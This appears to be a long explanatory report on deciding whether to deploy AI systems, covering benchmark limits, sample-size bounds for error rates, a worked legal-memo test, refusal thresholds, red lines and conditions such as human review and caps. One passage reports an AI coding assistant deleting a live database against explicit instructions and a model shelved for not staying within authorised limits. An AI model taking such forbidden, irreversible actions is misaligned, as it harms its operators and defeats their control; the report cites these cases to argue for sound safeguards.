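Even when two studies cover the same systems and the same requests, combining them can go wrong. Let B be a system's benchmark result, D the state of a draft it produces, and Z the state of the memo after a lawyer has reviewed it. The vertical bar means "given", so P(Z | B) is the probability of a final outcome given the benchmark result. Reynolds writes it as:

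P(Z | B) = sum over each draft state d of P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B)

In words, the probability of outcome Z for a system with a given score is a sum over the states a draft might be in. Each term is the probability of that state for a system with that score, multiplied by the probability that such a draft from such a system ends in Z. A benchmark study can supply P(D | B), how often systems with a given score produce defective drafts. A study of human review usually supplies P(Z | D), how often reviewers let a defect through, averaged over all the systems. But the formula requires P(Z | D, B), how often they let a defect through *for systems with that score*. Substituting the average is safe if, for drafts in the same state, the chance that review succeeds does not depend on the benchmark score.

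That condition could easily fail. A strong system may rarely invent a case but sometimes omit one, which is hard to spot, while a weak system may make up citations that any lawyer would catch. The hypothetical figures below illustrate the possible effect over 1,000 requests to each system.

| | Defective drafts | Caught in review | Defective final memos | Prediction from the average catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
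| High-scoring system | 100 | 54 | 46 | 10 |
| Low-scoring system | 400 | 396 | 4 | 40 |

Reviewers caught 450 of the 500 defects, or 90%. If they had caught 90% of each system's defects, 1% of the high scorer's memos and 4% of the low scorer's would still be defective after review. The actual figures are 4.6% and 0.4%. Both studies measured what they were designed to measure, but a firm that multiplied their results would have bought the worse system for its purposes.

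Nobody has shown that real systems differ this much, but the firm can check by recording what kind of defects it finds as well as how many. It could then combine the two studies' results separately for omissions and for invented citations.

### What an average leaves out

That repair works only if the original study kept the detail. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but was wrong for 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. Nobody could work out those two rates from the 90% figure. The paper also describes a system that was better overall than six radiologists at screening for breast cancer, yet missed some cancers that all six had found. A hospital could make good use of such a system alongside a radiologist, but if it used the average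 to justify replacing one, it would take a risk that the average doesn't show.

Averages can also hide changes on individual questions. Reynolds cites an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues added irrelevant text to benchmark questions and compared each model's scores before and after. In a typical comparison, scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven percentage points on average, but the total moved by less than one point because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. A stable total might satisfy the developer, but a firm whose requests resemble the questions that got worse would want to know about those losses.

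Burnell and colleagues recommend publishing the result for every test item, and cite an analysis that found only 4% of papers at top AI venues fully reported their results. Privacy or the need to keep questions secret can be a good reason to withhold some results. A developer could still show these to an auditor, or report results by type of question.

### When a test settles a decision

Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, offer a strict criterion for whether a benchmark contains enough information for a decision. The benchmark is complete for that decision if, for every possible set of test evidence, the same action is right for all the systems that would produce it. A benchmark is therefore incomplete if a system that should be deployed and one that should be refused would produce identical evidence.

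Two AI scribes could each score 12 out of 20 for accuracy, even if one makes mistakes in dates and spellings and the other in drug names. A clinic that files notes without reading them might accept the first but should certainly refuse the second. The clinic can't tell them apart by their total scores, or by any ranking, average or confidence estimate calculated only from those scores. It needs more evidence, and item-by-item marks might be enough.

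Mansouri and Arai illustrated the problem with simulated data. Each simulated candidate had eight hidden dimensions, and the benchmark's four measurements captured only three independent combinations of them. The quantity that mattered for deployment depended partly on combinations they missed. Mansouri and Arai used the benchmark results to calculate prediction ranges meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. The ranges did so 94.98% of the time for the measured quantity, but only 10.07% of the time for the unmeasured deployment quantity.

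Coverage fell because the width of each range came from the errors on the measured quantity. Those errors were small, so the ranges were narrow, and the unmeasured part moved the true deployment value well outside them. When the researchers set the ranges using data on the deployment quantity itself, coverage returned to 94.42%. The method was fine, but the original 95% guarantee applied only to the measured quantity.

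The 10% figure comes from a simulation. Mansouri and Arai built a gap into it and chose the gap's size, so the figure is not an estimate of how reliable real benchmarks are. Their real data come from toxicology, materials science and simple image classifiers, and none of these data involve language models.

Their criterion is also very demanding, because a single exception makes a benchmark incomplete. In the toxicology data, the results of seven laboratory tests almost never determined the result of an eighth with certainty. But guessing the eighth result by choosing the most common one among compounds with the same seven results was wrong for only 1.19% of compounds. An incomplete benchmark may therefore be good enough when mistakes do little harm.

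The missing measurement is worth making if it costs less than the errors it would prevent. In a materials database, Mansouri and Arai used predictions of one property to make decisions that depended on another, and 20.3% of the decisions were wrong. Measuring the second property wherever the predictions left doubt cut this to 0.128%, but required measuring over 97% of the materials. This was still worthwhile if each measurement cost less than 20.7% as much as a wrong decision. In the toxicology data, where guessing already worked well, the break-even point was only 1.18%. A hospital could use the same reasoning to decide whether to pay a doctor to check each AI summary, if it could estimate how many serious errors the checks would prevent.

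### How many clean cases it takes

Suppose the hospital has found the right thing to measure and sees no errors at all. How reassuring this is depends on the number of cases. If a system's true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would give such a record 5% of the time. Solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

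upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Cases with no errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 77.6% |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 99 | 2.98% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

An AI scribe that produced perfect notes for both of Ontario's recordings could still make errors in three-quarters of all consultations. At 95% confidence, showing that the error rate is below 3% takes 99 cases without an error, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. For larger samples with no errors, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives the approximate upper limit on the error rate.

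Any error raises the requirement. With one error, a tester needs 157 cases to support the same 3% limit, and with two errors, 208.

This kind of test can also reject good systems. A system with a true error rate of 1%, well under the 3% limit, has only a 37% chance of completing 99 cases without an error. At a true error rate of 0.1%, the chance is 91%. A tester who wants to avoid rejecting good systems should use more than the minimum number of cases and allow a few errors.

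### The same arithmetic for driving

For very rare harms, the amount of testing needed becomes impractical. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated it for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The death rate on American roads was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. An autonomous fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, about twelve and a half years.

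That requirement assumes the cars cause no deaths. If they caused deaths at the same rate as human drivers, and the developer wanted to estimate that rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles. That would take around 400 years, by which time the software would have changed completely.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, at about 77 per 100 million miles. A fleet could therefore show that it has injuries no more often than human drivers by driving 3.9 million miles without one, which would take roughly two months. Similarly, a hospital that can't wait to count deaths from AI notes can count the wrong doses that pharmacists intercept. This approach also requires evidence that the common event predicts the rare one, because a car might avoid minor collisions very well and still handle a rare, deadly situation badly.

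### Clustered cases, untested conditions and updates

The formula assumes that the cases are independent, that they are drawn from the work the system will do, and that the system stays the same. Real tests often violate all three assumptions, and each violation makes the evidence weaker than one would expect from the number of cases.

Cases from the same client, doctor or template tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians estimate the effect with a standard formula, in which m is the number of cases in each cluster and r is how strongly cases in a cluster correlate:

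effective number of cases = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Suppose a firm tests 200 memos, 20 from each of ten clients, and the results for memos from the same client have a correlation of 0.1. The 200 memos then provide as much evidence as about 69 independent ones (200 ÷ 2.9). If the firm finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is just over 4%, rather than the 1.5% it would be with 200 independent memos. If all 20 memos for a client always succeeded or failed together, the firm would have only ten independent cases, and the bound would be 26%.

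Untested conditions are more serious, because more testing under other conditions doesn't reduce the uncertainty about them. If 5% of a firm's requests are in French, and the system passed all 99 test cases but all were in English, the 3% bound applies only to the English requests. If the system failed on every French request, the overall error rate could be almost 8%. The firm could test some French requests or not use the system for them.

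An update can reset the count of cases to zero. A clinic that handles 50 suitable cases a month, with a vendor that changes the model every month, could never support a limit below 5.8% for any one version. Reynolds thinks the clinic can keep its rules for choosing cases, its reference answers and its scoring, and gather new results only for what the update could have affected. He concedes that models sometimes change too fast for the proposed use to be practical.

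### Half the time, or four times in five

Headline figures for AI systems often describe a success rate far below what most jobs require. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. For Claude Mythos Preview, the 50% time horizon was at least 16 hours, but the 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes. Someone who read only the first figure might consider giving the model a task that takes a person two working days, though it would be as likely to fail as to succeed.

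Even an 80% success rate means one failure in five, far more than a 3% limit allows. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the relation between task length and success. If that curve passed through both figures and kept its shape, the model would reach 99% success only on tasks that take a person about four minutes. This is a rough extrapolation, and METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Whatever the exact number, an employer who needs high reliability can't establish it from either horizon, and would have to test the model on many short tasks of the kind it wants done.

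A low success rate can be acceptable when failures are easy to notice and do little harm. A programmer who can test each attempt and discard the bad ones loses little from a model that succeeds half the time, but a patient can't discard a wrong dose after taking it.

### A worked example: the legal memo

Reynolds combines these ideas in an example with invented results. An employment-law group in Ontario is considering an application that searches its legal database and drafts one-page memos. A lawyer would check every memo line by line before it left the firm. The firm wants to use the application for two kinds of question: whether a termination clause is enforceable, and how much notice an employee should reasonably get.

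The firm develops its instructions and scoring on old files, then freezes the system. For the test, it takes 200 later requests of each kind, with no more than one from any client file, which removes much of the clustering. Before seeing any output, two lawyers independently list the authorities that each memo should cite. Without this list, the firm could check only the cases that the application found.

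The application drafts each memo twice. The second time, the firm inserts similar but irrelevant cases near the top of the search results to see whether they mislead the system. Different lawyers review the two versions, and scorers who don't know which version they are reading assess each memo before and after review. A memo is defective if a citation can't be traced to a source, a cited passage doesn't support the claim, or a required authority is missing.

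The firm fixes its rule in advance. It will accept defects in up to 3% of final memos, a limit it has to justify from the consequences of errors. It also sets a red line: no final memo may contain a citation that doesn't lead to a source, and good results elsewhere cannot offset a breach. A use is "supported" if the 95% upper bound on the defect rate is below 3% and no memo breaches the red line. It is "defeated" if the 95% lower bound is above 3% or any memo breaches the red line. Otherwise, it is "unresolved".

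| Request and search results | Defective drafts | Defective final memos | Bound | Red-line breaches | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, ordinary | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | upper 2.35% | 0 | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | upper 3.11% | 0 | Unresolved |
| Reasonable notice, ordinary | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | lower 5.90% | 2 | Defeated |
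| Reasonable notice, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | lower 8.41% | 3 | Defeated |

The first result supports using the application for termination clauses, with the same review and the same frozen system. It doesn't support skipping the review, using the application in another office, or installing a later version of the model.

With irrelevant cases added, 2 of 200 final memos were defective. The observed rate is 1%, but the data can't rule out a true rate slightly above the 3% limit. Eight more cases without a defect would have brought the bound under 3%. The firm should not keep adding cases until that happens, because a system that should fail would then get many chances to pass. It could plan a new sample of a fixed size instead. The firm also can't combine the second row with the first to get 3 defects in 400 memos and a bound of about 1.9%, because the memos come from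 the same 200 requests and half of them don't test how the system handles irrelevant cases.

For reasonable notice, even the lower bound is nearly twice the limit, and the reviewing lawyer missed two citations that led nowhere. A good record on termination clauses can't make up for this, even though both kinds of request fall under employment law and the drafts on notice were not dramatically worse. The main difference was in the review, which reduced defective memos from 38 to 1 for termination clauses but only from 52 to 18 for notice periods. If the firm had measured the review on termination clauses and applied the same rate to notice periods, it would have expected one or two defective memos instead of 18. The formula for P(Z | B) is meant to prevent this mistake, here with the kind of request in place of the benchmark score.

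Under this rule, even a good system would often fail to earn the verdict "supported." If the true defect rate were 1%, a sample of 200 would produce that verdict only about 40% of the time, because the rule allows at most one defective memo. The firm also tests four combinations, which gives a bad system several chances to pass. Each combination has up to a 5% chance of wrongly passing on the 3% limit, and Reynolds acknowledges that his procedure doesn't control the chance that at least one will. A firm that planned to adopt whichever uses happened to pass should demand stronger evidence for each.

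After a verdict of "supported", the firm still has to choose whether to use no assistant, let the application suggest searches, or let it draft with a full or lighter review. The best choice depends on lawyers' time and confidentiality as well as defects. If the evidence is instead insufficient, Mukundan and colleagues propose that an institution gather more, narrow the use or hold off. If the evidence contradicts the claim behind a use already under way, they say the institution should suspend the use and reconsider past decisions that relied on it.

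Few small firms could afford 400 requests, two sets of drafts and independent lists of authorities, and Reynolds says his design is not the minimum. A firm could check a modest number of closed files, run the application alongside its ordinary work for a while without sending out the application's memos, and keep a log of incidents. If it found no defects in 50 memos, it could claim a defect rate below about 6% for the kinds of request it had sampled. It would still have to treat the risk of rarer failures as unknown.

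## When should a failed test lead to refusal?

An employer whose AI system has failed a test can permit the use anyway, permit it with conditions, test further or refuse. The failure makes it less likely that the system is fit for the job, but the choice also depends on what the employer would gain or lose under each option, which the test didn't measure.

### Where a pass mark comes from

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no number. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) argues that measurement alone can't determine the number, because any pass mark reflects a judgement about how much harm is tolerable. Their example is software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in photographs of moles. They say it should perform better than dermatologists if a hospital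 uses it to replace yearly checks by a dermatologist, but a lower standard may be enough if family doctors use it alongside their own examinations.

Developers can make this judgement explicit by giving errors different weights. A weight of 20 on missed cancers, for example, means that missing one counts the same as sending 20 healthy people for further examination. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that choosing any such weight means assuming that a patient's death can be traded against the efficiency of a health service, which is ethically controversial. But a hospital that doesn't choose a weight still makes this trade, because any pass mark it sets will accept some missed cancers in exchange for fewer false alarms.

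### A worked example

Suppose an employer values its present practice, without the AI system, at zero. Unrestricted use of a fit system gains 1, while unrestricted use of an unfit one loses 10 because its errors reach customers. If someone checks every output, a fit system gains only 0.6, because checking takes time, and an unfit one loses only 1, because the checker catches most of the serious errors. The value of each kind of use is:

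value = (chance that the system is fit × gain) − (chance that it is unfit × loss)

The table uses the probabilities from the earlier example: 80% before any test, 57% after a failure on a loosely related test and 12% after a failure on a core subtask.

| Chance that the system is fit | Unrestricted use | Supervised use | Refusal | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −1.2 | +0.28 | 0 | Supervised use |
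| 57% | −3.7 | −0.09 | 0 | Refuse for now, or test further |
| 12% | −8.7 | −0.81 | 0 | Refuse |

At 80%, unrestricted use has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, so it was a bad idea even before the system failed a test. At 57%, supervised use is only slightly worse than present practice, and another test may be worth running.

Supervised use is better than refusal when the chance that the system is fit is above loss ÷ (loss + gain), which is 1 ÷ 1.6, or 62.5%. Dropping the supervision would gain another 0.4 if the system is fit and lose another 9 if it isn't, so it makes sense only when that chance is above 9 ÷ 9.4, or about 96%. The next table shows how these cut-offs change with the losses when the gains stay the same.

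| Loss if unfit: unrestricted / supervised | Supervise above | Drop supervision above | Best at 80% | Best at 57% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.1 | 14% | 50% | Unrestricted | Unrestricted |
| 10 / 0.5 | 45% | 96% | Supervised | Supervised |
| 10 / 1 | 63% | 96% | Supervised | Refuse or test |
| 10 / 3 | 83% | 95% | Refuse or test | Refuse or test |
| 100 / 10 | 94% | 99.6% | Refuse or test | Refuse or test |

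The loss under supervision affects the decision most. If the checkers miss more errors and this loss rises from 1 to 3, the employer should no longer allow even supervised use at 80%. Raising only the loss from unrestricted use, from 10 to 100, would not change the decision at these probabilities, because unrestricted use was already the worst option. An employer unsure what to do after a failed test may therefore learn more by measuring how many errors its staff catch than by debating how bad the worst error could be.

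Nobody knows these numbers exactly. Mukundan and colleagues suggest asking whether an action would remain justified across the whole range of values the evidence supports. If the employer thinks the chance that the system is fit is between 65% and 90%, supervised use is the best choice throughout that range. If the range is 50% to 75%, the best choice depends on where in the range the true chance lies, which is a reason to look for more evidence.

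### When another test is worth its cost

Doctors face a similar choice between treating a patient, running a test first and doing neither. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two cut-offs for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability is below the lower cut-off and treat without testing if it is above the upper one. A test is worthwhile only between the two, where its result could change the decision.

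Suppose the employer can run a second test on samples of the real work. Fit systems fail this test 10% of the time, and unfit ones fail it 80% of the time. In the earlier example, 420 systems failed the loosely related test, of which 240 were fit. Of these 420, 216 fit systems and 36 unfit ones would pass the second test. A system that passed would have an 86% chance of being fit, so supervised use would be worth 0.37. The employer would refuse a system that failed. Since 60% of the systems would pass, running the second test is worth 0.6 × 0.37, or about 0.22, before subtracting its cost. Refusing immediately is worth zero, so the second test is worth running if it costs less than 0.22.

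The same test would not be useful for a system that had failed the core subtask. Passing would raise its chance of being fit from 12% to about 38%, still well below the 62.5% needed for supervised use. The employer would refuse the system whatever the result, so there is no reason to pay for the test unless the vendor has changed something first.

A second test adds less evidence if the system could fail both tests because of the same weakness, such as misreading scanned documents. The same is true of running one question repeatedly.

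### Averages and red lines

The worked example lets gains make up for losses. Averaging test scores does the same, and it can hide the failures that matter. The F1 score, a common summary of how well software like the melanoma detector performs, combines recall (the share of cancers it finds) with precision (the share of its alarms that are correct). Software that finds every cancer but is wrong in half of its alarms scores 0.67, the same as software that misses half of all cancers but never raises a false alarm.

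When a test marks a red line, good results on other tests can't make up for failing it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, average an agent's consistency, robustness and predictability into one score but keep safety out of it. If safety were included, an agent that behaved safely 99% of the time and caused catastrophic harm the other 1% could look excellent. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes this pattern as common among AI agents, whose failures are mostly benign but occasionally catastrophic.

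Even the separate safety score that Rabanser and colleagues use is a kind of average. It equals 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity, where a low-severity violation counts as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a high-severity violation in 1%. A buyer who wants a red line should therefore set it on high-severity violations directly, not on the score.

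A system can also reduce average harm while increasing harm to one group. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, imagine a driving system that halves total road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. They expect some of the people affected to object. They propose defining safety as meeting a set of constraints. One is sufficiently low overall risk, and others could cover traffic law or harm to vulnerable groups.

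Konrad and colleagues apply a red-line rule to the safeguards around a system. If any required safeguard is missing, the deployment doesn't get permission until someone redesigns it. They list six safeguards: a defined domain, independent checks, monitoring, a named accountable party, a way for affected people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing permission. The rule seems right for safeguards because they depend on each other; even excellent monitoring, for example, achieves little if nobody can withdraw the system.

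Averaging a failed test with other results is defensible when the harms are small and reversible and fall on the people who benefit. A clinic can reasonably accept clumsier formatting in exchange for faster notes. A red line, where failing one test means refusal, is more appropriate when the harm is irreversible, when it falls on people who gain nothing, or when the other results are worthless unless the system passes that test. Ontario's rules let an AI scribe win approval with no points for accuracy because they averaged scores where at least one red line was needed.

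However, red lines increase false refusals. A fit system with a 98% chance of meeting each of 20 independent requirements would fail at least one about a third of the time. A rule that never allows a certain kind of error would eventually exclude almost any system that handles enough cases. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) similarly argues that vehicles can't provide mobility without some risk, so regulation based on an absolute idea of safety could keep them off the road.

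### When one failure is enough

One failed test can justify refusal without evidence from other tasks if four conditions hold:

- The failed task is a necessary part of the job.
- The error would be severe, and nobody would catch it in time.
- No restriction on the use would avoid it.
- The failure recurs under fair testing.

Suppose an AI scribe repeatedly confuses two drugs, and a clinic files the scribe's notes unread. The clinic could still use it if a doctor confirmed every drug name before filing the note. If the doctors don't have time for that, the clinic should refuse the scribe, even if it does everything else well.

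Restrictions are less dependable when the failure is in how the system behaves. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Another instruction would be a poor safeguard, because the assistant had already ignored one. Giving it access only to a copy of the database would work better, because that doesn't rely on obedience. If the job requires access to the live database and the company couldn't undo the damage, refusing deployment is safer. OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model similarly failed to stay reliably within authorised limits.

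Fair testing means ruling out chance, a faulty test harness, errors in the answer key and an unlucky selection of tasks as causes of a failure. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* warns that decisions about deploying agents can vary with the sample of tasks, their mix of difficulty and the judge who scores them. An employer should therefore check that the system also fails on new examples of the same task, scored by a different judge, before treating the failure as decisive.

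Some refusals cover much more than these conditions support. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) cites a judicial statement that general-purpose generative AI tools "are not suitable for legal writing and legal research". Lawyers can catch invented cases by opening every citation, so restricting use to lawyers who do this could prevent at least that error. A court that keeps receiving unchecked filings may reasonably doubt that lawyers will check, but it is then objecting to the supervision as much as to the tools. The paper itself recommends that users set reliability thresholds by task, tool and type of data.

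### Refusing over an unrelated failure

These conditions wouldn't disqualify an AI scribe for failing the car-wash riddle, because no clinic needs its scribe to plan errands. The best argument for refusing it anyway is that the failure shows its errors are unpredictable. Supervisors check most carefully where they expect mistakes. If a system handles difficult cases but fails an easy one, they no longer know where to look and can't estimate the losses in the worked example.

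*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris et al., 2025) illustrates the value of predictable errors with two driving systems. One always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night, while the other performs better overall but fails at random. Suppose the first fails on 10% of trips, all of them at night, and the second on 4%. A driver who takes over at night avoids every failure of the first system but has no similar way to avoid those of the second, so the first is safer to use even though it fails more often.

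Language models make errors that are hard to anticipate. *Large Language Models* (2024) cites one that could reliably calculate (9/5)x + 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but not (7/5)x + 31. To explain how a more capable model can do worse in use, Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees the second model solve the harder calculus problems may trust it with the simpler ones too, so its error rate in use is higher.

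This is a good reason to be cautious, but one riddle is weak evidence that a particular system is unpredictable. The car-wash question became famous because so many models failed it, and people rarely share the thousands of easy questions that models answer correctly. The failure shows that some people had wrong expectations, which they may be able to correct. An employer who already knows that models miss unstated requirements can predict this failure and check for others like it.

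Testers can also measure predictability directly. Pacchiardi and colleagues pair each model with an assessor, a program that estimates how likely the model is to succeed at a task before it tries. The user gives the model only the tasks with a high enough estimate. The tester then reports what share of tasks the model can take while keeping its error rate below a chosen limit, such as 5%. In one of their illustrations, a system that gets 66% of questions right ranks below one that gets 50% right, because the less accurate system's errors are much easier to predict. An employer can try a crude version by asking staff to write down, before a trial of 50 real tasks, which ones they expect the system to get right.

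A failed test may well support refusal. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability, and they single out predictability as an area that needs work. Software that predicts how models will perform can also make the same mistakes as people. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) examined the 100 largest errors in predicting models' accuracy from descriptions of tasks, and found that 22 came mainly from assuming that a model's general abilities carry over equally well to different tasks. A 5% limit is also too loose for most high-stakes work.

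A narrower use may avoid the problem even if many errors remain unpredictable. In Gans's model with randomly scattered knowledge points, suppose a user is no better off relying on the AI for everything than doing without it. If this user could see where the AI was reliable and used it only there, Gans's formulas imply that it would be worth about a third as much as a flawless AI. A user who can't see this might still limit the damage from unpredicted errors by choosing tasks whose results are easy to check or undo. The unpredictability argument is therefore strongest for uses where nobody can tell where the AI is reliable and the results are hard to check or undo.

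### Better than whom?

Many people would permit an AI system that performs at least as well as a person. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether this means an average person or the best one, and whether the system has to outperform the person on every measure. Whether a system passes can depend on these choices. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) notes that developers could compare a self-driving car with all human drivers or only with unimpaired ones. The average for all drivers is a lower standard because it includes drunk drivers. The paper also recommends comparing accident rates under the same driving conditions, since a national average includes roads that the car may never use.

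The fairest comparison for an employer is usually between the AI system and whatever the employer would use otherwise. A clinic that already has an AI scribe should compare a new scribe with the current one, even if both make fewer errors than a doctor typing late at night. A clinic without one should compare the new scribe with the notes its doctors actually write.

Legal scholars have proposed more general standards. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests an AI system should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation, and expects regulators to raise the standard as AI improves. It acknowledges that most human activities have no agreed measure of performance. The standard is easier to apply to reading medical scans than to a duty such as "reasonable care", which judges assess by imagining what they would have done themselves.

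Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, thinks that comparing AI only with people is too lenient, because AI can and should outperform them at many tasks. Comparing it only with other AI is often impossible, because there are too few similar systems. He would call an AI system negligent if it causes injury more often than the average for people and AI systems doing the same thing. This standard becomes stricter as safer systems spread. If people cause 2 injuries per million miles driven and AI systems cause 1, the average is 1.9 when AI drives 10% of the miles and 1.1 when it drives 90%.

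This feature is attractive, but it could count against some useful systems. When the combined rate is 1.1, a new system with a rate of 1.5 would be negligent, even though it would prevent injuries wherever it replaced a human driver. Diamantis's standard also concerns who should pay after an injury, not who may deploy a system. A regulator could reasonably permit the new system for people who would otherwise drive themselves, but still make its developer pay for the harm it causes.

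### What refusal costs

Present practice can cause harm even when it is valued at zero. If a clinic loses staff and its existing notes get worse, an AI scribe becomes more valuable by comparison, even though its test results are the same. If this change were worth 0.2 in the worked example, the value of supervised use at 57% would rise from −0.09 to +0.11, and the clinic should permit it. Anyone deciding whether to refuse a system should therefore consider what people will do without it.

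Refusal can also create legal risk. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that where the law requires what is reasonably practicable, or what a competent professional would do, using a cost-effective tool that outperforms people can become mandatory. It cites enforcement against Westpac, an Australian bank, and Crown, a casino operator, for lacking adequate automated systems. These cases suggest that refusing a proven tool may eventually require as much justification as adopting an unproven one. However, they concerned established forms of monitoring, so they don't show that a hospital must buy an AI scribe.

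### Should AI meet a stricter standard than people?

There are reasonable arguments for holding AI to a stricter standard. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues mention possible bias and the difficulty of contesting a system's decisions. *From Process to Evidence* quotes a representative of pro bono organisations who worried that AI tools are "confidently wrong" and that people see them as more reliable. Copies of a system can also fail together. Koopman and Widen describe robotaxis that were stranded together in San Francisco, apparently because a concert overloaded the mobile phone network. Human drivers would be unlikely to all stop for that reason.

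The wrong drug harms a patient equally whether a person or an AI made the mistake. If AI has to be far better than people before it may be used, people will keep making errors that a slightly better system would have prevented. A stricter standard for AI should therefore be based on a specific difference between AI and human errors, rather than a general distrust of machines.

An AI system may need to be more accurate than people to meet the same standard for final results, because its errors can be harder to catch. Suppose doctors make errors in 1% of notes and colleagues catch 90% of them, leaving errors in 0.1% of notes. An AI scribe makes errors in only 0.8% of notes, but its errors look more plausible, so colleagues catch only half, leaving errors in 0.4%. To match the doctors, the scribe would have to cut its error rate to 0.2%, or the clinic would have to catch seven out of eight of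 its errors.

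## What conditions can be attached to a permission, and do they work?

Each condition attached to a permission needs its own evidence. For example, if a clinic permits an AI scribe on the condition that doctors catch seven out of eight of its errors, patients are safe only if the doctors do catch that many. The clinic therefore needs evidence about its doctors as well as about the scribe.

| Condition | Risk it reduces | Evidence it needs | How it fails |
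|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on task, user and place | Work unlike the test | Results for each permitted use, and a count of requests outside it | Users bring other work and nothing stops them |
| Human review | Errors that reach people they can harm | Share of errors that reviewers catch in the real workflow | Reviewers trust the output or lack time |
| Caps on volume or value | Large losses before anyone notices | Loss per error and time to notice | Managers raise the cap after a quiet spell |
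| Staged expansion | Finding a fault at full scale | Results that meet a target set in advance | Later stages bring harder cases |
| Abstention when uncertain | Guesses on hard cases | Error rate on the cases the system accepts | The system is wrong without being uncertain |
| Monitoring | Rare errors and slow decline | Number of uses, and a search for unreported errors | Staff count only the complaints they receive |
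| Retesting after updates | A new version that is worse | The same cases run on both versions | The vendor changes the model without notice |
| Expiry and revocation | A bad permission that continues | Thresholds, and a named person who can act | Staff can no longer work without the system |

### Limits, caps and abstention

Limits on task, user and place work best when software enforces them. A pharmacy's software can reject any drug that isn't on an approved list, while a rule against pasting in unapproved kinds of document depends on staff remembering it. Konrad and colleagues suggest measuring how well such a limit holds by the share of logged requests that fall inside it. An employer who approved a system for summarising contracts might read 200 requests and find that 30 asked for legal advice, which the tests didn't cover.

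The limit also has to match the evidence. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of software that looks for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, in photographs of the eye. A study by Gulshan and others found such software highly accurate compared with ophthalmologists' judgements. Since the disease also has visible signs, there is good reason to trust the software for that task. Using it to decide whom a particular clinic should treat would need more evidence, because the clinic's patients and the quality of its photographs may differ from those in the study.

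A cap on volume or value limits the damage done before somebody notices a fault. Suppose an AI agent issues 200 refunds a day, 2% of them are mistaken, and staff take two weeks to notice. If software caps each refund at $50, the company loses at most $2,800 (200 × 14 × 0.02 × $50). Caps are particularly useful for AI because, as Reynolds points out, one component can repeat the same error at high volume. They are less useful when a single error is irreversible, because a system limited to ten patients a day can still give one of them the wrong drug.

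Abstention means that the system passes some cases to a person. It reduces errors only if the system passes on cases it would have got wrong, so the useful figure is the error rate on the cases it keeps. A system can look cautious by handing over many easy cases while keeping hard ones that it gets wrong. Fixed rules for when to hand over a case are easier to test than a model's estimate of its own uncertainty. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes such rules for Legion, a company whose software renews prescriptions in a state pilot. The software must pass the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidality, severe side effects, signs of mania or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a person. The software still has to recognise these signs in what the patient tells it.

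### When reviewers catch errors

Reviewers can fail because they can't tell a good output from a bad one, or because they can tell but object too rarely. Markus Langer and colleagues have applied this distinction from signal detection theory to human oversight of AI. Reviewers who can't spot errors need training or better information, while those who spot errors but let them through may need more time, or a manager who doesn't complain about delays.

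Review can get harder as the system improves. Suppose a reviewer flags 90% of bad outputs and, by mistake, 5% of good ones. If 20% of outputs are bad, the reviewer will raise 180 correct flags and 40 false alarms per 1,000 outputs. If only 1% are bad, the reviewer will raise 9 correct flags and about 50 false alarms. A reviewer who learns that more than four in five of their flags were mistaken will probably flag less.

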